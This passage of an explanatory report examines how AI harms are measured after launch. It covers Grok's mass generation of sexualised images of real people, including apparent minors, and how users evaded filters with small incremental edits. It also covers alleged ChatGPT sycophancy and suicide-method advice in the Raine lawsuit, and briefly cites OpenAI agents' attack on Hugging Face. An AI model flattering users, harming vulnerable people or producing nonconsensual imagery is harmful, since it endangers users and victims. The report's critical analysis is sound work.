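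The clinicians offer a partly independent check. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and saw a smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with an older, more sycophantic model. In 23% to 29% of cases, they disagreed with one another about whether an answer was acceptable. The update very probably helped, but the clinicians' figures of 39% to 52% are a safer guide to how much it helped on hard cases than the jump from 27% to 92%.

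### Misuse and banned accounts

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on people who abuse its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including a job scam probably run from Cambodia, spam comments apparently from the Philippines, and covert propaganda with possible links to Russia and Iran. The October 2025 report of the same title describes a scam network that tried to use ChatGPT to make its existing work more efficient. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users had sought help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information.

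Most of these people used ChatGPT to do familiar things faster or in better English. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used it to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less like a non-native speaker. One network that had previously run "pig butchering" scams, in which criminals befriend victims before persuading them to invest, replied to a stranger's Facebook post with a message about golf. The report's announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that abusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models, so a ban at one company may interrupt only part of an operation.

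The reports are useful to investigators and other companies, but they can't show how common misuse is. A company bans the abusers it finds, and the number it finds depends on how hard it looks and how well the abusers hide. If bans double in a year, there may be twice as many fraudsters, or the company may have hired more investigators. One operation can also use dozens of accounts and open new ones after a ban. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they favour organised networks over, say, a man who uses a chatbot to write threatening messages to his former wife. Anthropic's reports on the accounts it bans have the same limits.

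A company could get closer to a real count by comparing two independent ways of finding abusers. Suppose one method finds 200 fraudulent accounts, another finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The second method found 15% of the accounts that the first one found. If its 150 accounts are also 15% of all fraudulent accounts, the total is about 1,000. The true number would probably be higher, because accounts that evade one method tend to evade the other.

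### Grok's image editing

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult images on Grok's own website. Grok also has an account on X, where anyone can mention it in a post and get a public reply. During December, users increasingly asked this account to undress people in photos. On 29 December X added a feature for altering real photos, and the requests surged.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making a sexual fake of a real person used to require a suitable tool, a photo of the victim, a private place to generate the picture and somewhere to publish it. On X, a single reply to a woman's post could now replace all of these, and the result appeared in public beneath her own photo. Simple requests worked without a jailbreak, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that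 investigates technology companies.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X would have counted the new feature as a success if it had looked only at engagement.

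X's safety team first responded officially on Saturday 3 January. It blamed users for requesting illegal images and threatened to suspend their accounts, but it announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) On 9 January, or late on 8 January according to The New York Times, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that accounts with paid verification had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

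On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also promised to stop users from generating such pictures where they are illegal, but it wasn't immediately clear where that was, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Regulators in several countries had already opened investigations.

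Conger and colleagues found that under the new rules, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to generate sexual images in private. X took 11 days to introduce its first restriction and 16 days to announce one aimed at the harm itself, compared with about a day for Google's response to problems with Gemini in 2024.

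### Three counts of the pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that had tested image generators in 2024, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled these up to the total of about 4.62 million images:

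12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error for all sexualised images is 0.7 percentage points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. For images of children it is 0.1 points, which is large relative to their 0.5% share, so the estimate of 23,300 could reasonably be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

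Mistakes by the AI tool could affect the total much more than sampling error. If 5% of the images it labelled as sexualised were not, the total would be 150,000 too high, about five times the sampling margin of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution because CCDH relied on such a tool.

CCDH's definition was also broad. It counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count. CCDH didn't examine the users' requests or the original photos. As The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes, it therefore couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented a person, whether the original was already sexualised,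 or whether the person had agreed.

The New York Times and AI Forensics made their own estimates. AI Forensics published its figures in the report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) in the first days of the scandal.

| | CCDH | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, collected without filtering by content |
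| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing in the AI Forensics sample, so about 43% of all its images showed women dressed this way. That is close to the 41% The New York Times found, although most of the AI Forensics sample came from before the surge. CCDH's share is higher at least partly because CCDH also counted men and people in sexual poses in ordinary clothes.

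All three used AI models to label the images, with limited human checking. Reporters at The New York Times reviewed a selection by hand. Bouchaud examined 100 images and found similar proportions, but a check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it could detect a model that was badly wrong but not one that was slightly too strict or too lenient.

The figures for children need the most care. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this included children in ordinary clothes. Applying the 2% to all 4.6 million images would give about 92,000, including images that weren't sexualised. When Bouchaud checked these images by hand, 30 showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, compared with the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample of the same size. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The studies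 covered different periods and may have judged age and clothing differently. Both show that Grok made such pictures, and 30 cases in a sample should have been enough for X to switch the feature off.

Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of the 101 images of children identified by CCDH were still public on 15 January. Engadget reported that images could still be opened through their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

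By CCDH's figures, Grok posted an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, it would have posted about 1.6 million in the six days between X's first official response and its first restriction. X knew about the problem during those days, so this part of the harm came from its decision to keep the feature running.

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated in December that Grok was making roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. CCDH's much higher estimate works out at 190 a minute. Neither estimate disproves the other, because Copyleaks made its estimate before most of the surge and was trying to count only images made without consent.

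### Consent and the count after the restrictions

No count establishes how many of the 3 million images were made without the consent of the person shown, but there is indirect evidence that many were. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of these replies were to somebody else's post. These figures cover all requests to Grok, including ordinary questions, so they don't give a rate for images. Some of the women depicted also publicly demanded that their pictures be deleted.

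Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, got closer to measuring consent by studying the requests together with the images. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after both restrictions. They used ten research accounts to open the page of Grok's latest replies at random times and record the conversations shown there. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

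An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request intimate imagery of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One of the researchers checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of these, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. But wording is an imperfect sign of consent, since a user can pretend to be the victim, and a couple can agree to make a picture that only one of them requests.

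Without the human check, the model would have put the share at 5.3%. The model may also have missed more cases than the researchers suggest. They tested it on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had cleared, and it missed very few. But it had cleared more than 47,000 in the full collection. If it was wrong about one in every 100 of those, it missed about 470 cases, and the true share was about 4%. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could raise the share further, since X may have deleted some of the worst pictures.

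The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions, because the two figures count different things. CCDH counted any picture that met its definition, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which someone explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and got it. AI Forensics provides a better comparison because it used one measure throughout. It found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of this fall came before X announced its second restriction, so X had probably begun to block some requests without saying so.

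The Delft study also shows why the remaining abuse was hard to block. Users often made a series of small edits, such as opening a button, changing a fabric or turning the person round, and 75% of the confirmed cases combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that checks each request separately could let all of these edits through. Banning accounts would have helped more, because nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases and 170 repeat users for 56%. But bans would have come too late to prevent the cases involving the other 669 users, who appeared only once.

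Nearly a quarter of the people targeted seemed to be private individuals, but this figure is unreliable. When the researchers checked how the model had classified targets as celebrities, content creators or private individuals, it was right only 52% of the time. About 81% of targets appeared to be women, and the model was far more accurate at classifying whether a target appeared to be a woman.

None of these counts covers what people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but it did not describe them as a random sample. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts found topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum whose users said they had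 made them with Grok. The counts on X may therefore have fallen partly because people moved to places where nobody outside xAI could count the pictures.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens from outside

Outsiders can't read private chats, but they can open accounts and test the public product. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, did this with ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, gives the results. The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

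Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a doctor. The table gives the share of answers to these 201 prompts that included each kind of help.

| Kind of help | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
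| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline result, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, is accurate. But the referral rate fell only from 77% to 74%, a change that could easily be chance on 201 prompts. The drop in answers that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance. It was largest for depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

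The new teen settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI released several new models during September, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate their effects from those of the settings. It also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the answers. The psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed the answers thought much of the content was clinically sound. ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or starvation plans, and it refused sexual role-play.

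The test of alerts to parents caused the sharpest dispute. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert. In the longer tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. The two sent before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message, while the two sent after the launch arrived within an hour. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, so a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time might not trigger one.

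OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing probably ended before then. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as calling the findings "inaccurate" for this reason. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It stood by its conclusion but didn't say how many accounts were in each group, which readers would need to know to judge the test. But OpenAI added the three-hour delay to its help pages only after the institute's test, so a parent who had just linked an account at the time would have had no reason to think the alerts weren't working yet.

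OpenAI has a stronger case on age prediction. In tests lasting seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote about middle school and puberty, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but the accounts never switched to the version for teenagers. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's reply that a prediction can take up to two weeks because the company uses several signals, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The institute therefore can't say that age prediction would have failed, but it showed that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week in the adult version.

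OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline information appearing for users under 18 during the same period. Both sides could be right, because the number of teenagers who saw a hotline could have risen while the share who saw one fell. If 1,000 teenagers had mentioned suicide in July and ChatGPT had shown a hotline to 88% of them, 880 would have seen it. If 1,500 had mentioned suicide in September and ChatGPT had shown a hotline to 77% of them, 1,155 would have seen it. Fried's report includes no figures from OpenAI that would show whether this happened.

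Testers also found problems they weren't looking for. When one tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two answers the user preferred, as part of a product test. This adds to the case for keeping minors and people in crisis out of such product experiments.

The institute gave ChatGPT its lowest grade, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18. The rating combines the severity of possible harm with its likelihood. ChatGPT refused most dangerous requests, but a failure on one of the severest harms can determine the result. The institute discloses on its Youth AI Safety Institute page that it receives money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. ABC News notes that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders.

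Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 but has since added harder tests, so its earlier ratings don't show whether ChatGPT has become more dangerous. Testing several products in the same way is more informative. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and specialists at Stanford found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people, so a parent couldn't solve the problem by switching between them.

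Outside tests measure how a chatbot responds to particular prompts, but not how often real teenagers write similar ones. After CCDH tested ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test* noted that it was unclear how many real teenagers had received such advice. Only OpenAI could work out that number.

### Incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of news reports about harm from AI. It lists the whole Grok episode as one entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), and the AI Incident Database likewise groups two of Apple's false headlines into one entry. The number of entries can also rise just because reporters become more interested in AI.

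Such databases can also introduce mistakes. The AI-written summary for the Grok entry describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, but CCDH didn't report how many lacked consent, according to AFP.

Databases are better for finding out what kinds of failure have already happened. A company about to launch an image editor could look up earlier cases, test for each of them, and see how long other companies took to respond. But it would find little about harms that victims keep private.

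### Who can measure prevalence

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them in public. The New York Times got the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X, and the Delft researchers recorded what any visitor to Grok's page could have seen. X could still limit what they learned by deleting posts before anyone sampled them or by restricting access to its data. According to Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated systems, from researching such images.

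The pictures were also easy to count because they were common. A researcher could estimate a share of 65% to within a tenth of its value from a random sample of about 200 images. Estimating OpenAI's 0.07% equally well would require about 550,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT users who agreed to let the researcher read their conversations. Volunteers would be easier to find, but people in the middle of a psychotic episode are probably among the least likely to volunteer.

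OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta run the servers that handle the conversations, so they don't have to recruit anyone. But they have good reasons not to hand over private chats about suicide or illness. An outside auditor could instead work inside a company, check a random sample of conversations and publish only the totals. Checking the conversations that a detection system had flagged would be fairly quick, but finding those it had missed would take far longer. If it missed 70 users in a million, the auditor would have to review the conversations of about 43,000 unflagged users to have a 95% chance of finding even one who was missed.

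Companies could resolve some disputes with much less than an audit. The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked them to share data and the results of their internal safety assessments. OpenAI could largely settle the argument about hotlines by publishing two weekly figures for users under 18: the number of conversations its systems flagged for suicide or self-harm, and the share of those in which ChatGPT showed a hotline.

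## Evidence from employees, lawsuits and regulators

Outsiders also learn about launches from the people who worked on them, and from courts and regulators that can make a company hand over records. It matters whether a claim in this evidence comes from an accuser, the company, a document or a judge.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The best-known employee account concerns the launch of GPT-4o. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the testers fitted their work into a week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three people behind the account said, "We basically failed at the process." All three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

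OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, confirmed that they took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". His team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators ready in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

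The fallback makes the fixed date less worrying, because OpenAI could have kept the date and changed the model. But the fallback would have worked only if someone recognised an alarming result in time, and the team had warned the company's safety advisers that there would be little time to analyse the results.

The single week covered only the catastrophic-risk tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. External red teaming had begun about two months before the launch. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it really mattered.

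In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing further. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. The tests had also become less thorough. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

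Automated tools can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. The claim that OpenAI also devoted fewer resources to testing is more worrying. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. But that update had narrowed the policy. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. GPT-4o had received its "medium" rating a year earlier because of persuasion.

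### What employees can establish

Anonymous testimony is most reliable when the company confirms it. OpenAI and the three anonymous sources agree that the GPT-4o tests took a week, so readers don't have to trust the sources on that point. Employees can also establish that staff objected, or that the party invitations came before the tests, but not that another month of testing would have revealed a fault, because nobody ran longer tests.

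Eight sources are better than one, but people who contact reporters aren't a random sample of the staff. A reader also can't tell whether the eight saw the same events or repeated the same office talk. Critics and satisfied employees alike may have incomplete information. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

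Accounts from named witnesses are easier to check. William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He resigned in February 2024, so he can't have been describing the GPT-4o tests that spring. Jan Leike, who resigned days after GPT-4o's launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced systems, so his complaint is better evidence about the company's priorities than about that week.

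### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, in the first case of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out the family's current claims and treats GPT-4o as a defective product.

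The complaint alleges that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. ChatGPT allegedly gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The Raines blame design features including memory that was on by default, humanlike expressions of empathy, flattery, and replies that invited him to keep talking.

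The Raines make seven legal claims, four of which concern the product itself. These four allege strict liability and negligence, each for both the design and the warnings. Under strict liability, a maker can be responsible for a defective design or a missing warning even if it was careful. To prove negligence, the family has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

The complaint also alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's release forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by one day, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Washington Post article supports neither allegation. The complaint says that OpenAI squeezed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week, but the week described in the article covered only the tests for catastrophic harm. The Tech Justice Law Project, which also represents the family, says it expects to prove that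 the safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, quit over it. Internal emails or sworn testimony could settle both points.

Documents support some other claims more firmly. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to give people in distress a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, which still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it.

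The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower. Someone who confides that they feel suicidal isn't necessarily asking for content that promotes suicide. The documents prove that OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in these conversations, but not that it did so to keep people talking for commercial reasons, as the family claims.

The complaint uses OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, to criticise the earlier tests of GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it single prompts, but 73.5% on a newer test with longer conversations. The newer test also used harder examples, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI's outside red-teamers did hold longer conversations with GPT-4o. Still, a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence of how the model would respond to a teenager who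 sent hundreds of messages a day.

OpenAI published the most damaging document itself, on the day the family sued. In a blog post quoted in the complaint, it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but did not say when. The date matters because, to win its claim about warnings, the family has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the danger while Adam was using the product.

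### OpenAI's defence

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

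ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still given him dangerous information later, a pattern OpenAI described in its blog post. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but he was also the kind of user the safeguards were meant to protect.

OpenAI also blamed "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The claim that such use was unforeseeable is weak, because OpenAI's Model Spec contained instructions for conversations about self-harm.

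### Where the cases stand

So far the rulings have mostly been about procedure. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until a judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order does not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In August another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families' cases were still pending on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described them as a test of whether the law can hold the company responsible.

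A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a related wrongful-death suit while the state cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that what a company knows about the risk of a chatbot user harming others may differ from what it knows about the risk of a user harming himself. A win for one family therefore wouldn't automatically decide another's case. The judge in an earlier suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, let most of the family's claims go ahead and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That ruling makes it harder for a chatbot company to get a case dismissed early, but the judge did not find that the product had caused a death.

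### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm include encouragement of delusions, failure to discourage suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

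Among other allegations, the states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and of using sycophancy and displays of emotion to make users dependent. They also cite OpenAI's statements about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

In a deception case, a state has to show that OpenAI's claims about safety were misleading, but unlike the plaintiffs in the Raine case, it generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The company's public promises are therefore important evidence. The complaints cite an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research and the age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

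The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so their lawsuits don't amount to eight independent investigations. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The suits are less than two months old, and nearly everything in them is still allegation. Florida had already filed its own complaint on 1 June, so judges in nine states may answer much the same questions differently.

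### Official action over Grok

Governments acted much faster over Grok's image editing. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, 12 days after X added the feature, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. X had just limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, but Malaysia's regulator objected that the company relied too heavily on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised more safeguards.

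A national block works immediately and without the company's cooperation. But it also cuts off harmless users, and a government that lifts it in return for promises needs some way to check them. X announced its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing three days after Malaysia's block. The blocks may have contributed, but other governments were also pressing X at the time. Conger and colleagues list investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States.

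Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both asked whether X had properly assessed the risks before it offered the feature. The investigations show that the regulators have suspicions, but a finding against X would require evidence of what the company did before the launch, which a count of the pictures can't provide. Fines could reach 10% of X's worldwide revenue under the British law and 6% under the EU law.

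The Commission had already fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, but for other failures, including its refusal to give researchers access to public data. Marsh describes one such case, in which AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to study tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and received a standard rejection that X had also sent to many other applicants. Apple's and Google's app stores gave AlgorithmWatch access fairly easily.

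Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added the ban through an amendment that took effect in July. The ban should be easiest to enforce against apps made only for this purpose. General image editors are harder to judge because of the small, harmless-looking edits that the Delft researchers found with Grok.

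Four plaintiffs have sued xAI over Grok's deepfakes, and the judge has let them remain anonymous, according to KQED. Victims of sexual deepfakes may choose not to sue if they have to give their names publicly.

### Late and missing system cards

Before 2026, publishing a system card was largely voluntary in the United States, and companies sometimes released a model before reporting on its safety. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card 87 days after launching the model's text features. It released its research assistant, deep research, to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February, when it extended access to cheaper plans, so only the early subscribers used the tool before the safety information was available.

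Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", much as Apple had cited its "beta" label to excuse false headlines. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told reporters that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI published some safety scores on a new web page. Although a less advanced model is unlikely to pose a new catastrophic risk, it can still flatter users or give a teenager bad advice. OpenAI based the exemption on the model's general ability, which is a poor guide to those harms.

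A company that publishes no system card may still have tested its model, but outsiders can't check whether it did or what it found. Lawsuits may discourage disclosure, since the Raines took one of their most useful figures from a system card that OpenAI had chosen to publish. A legal duty to publish reduces this problem because a company can no longer protect itself by withholding test results.

### What the law requires at launch

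Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

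SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that contributed to 50 suicides in separate conversations would probably not meet this definition. The law's threshold for computing power creates another gap, because a company that trains a model more efficiently may fall below it without making the model any safer.

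The law wouldn't have forbidden the one-week test of GPT-4o either. It sets no minimum time for testing, so a company can test for a week if its own framework allows it. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it. The three people who spoke to The Washington Post might now have an alternative to talking to a reporter. But an employee worried about emotional dependence would have to rely on other laws for protection.

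New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. That is little compared with the value of a successful launch to OpenAI or Google, though a public finding that the company broke the law might cost it more.

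The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Much of this documentation goes to regulators and business customers, so the public may never see it. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and it bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses such as young age. Extreme sycophancy might break the ban on manipulation, but ordinary flattery probably wouldn't.

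| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main concern | Must officials approve a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | In force | Large-scale risk | No |
| EU AI Act, bans and chatbot notices | In force | Harm to users and victims | No |
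| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the US Congress | Dangers from advanced models | Yes |

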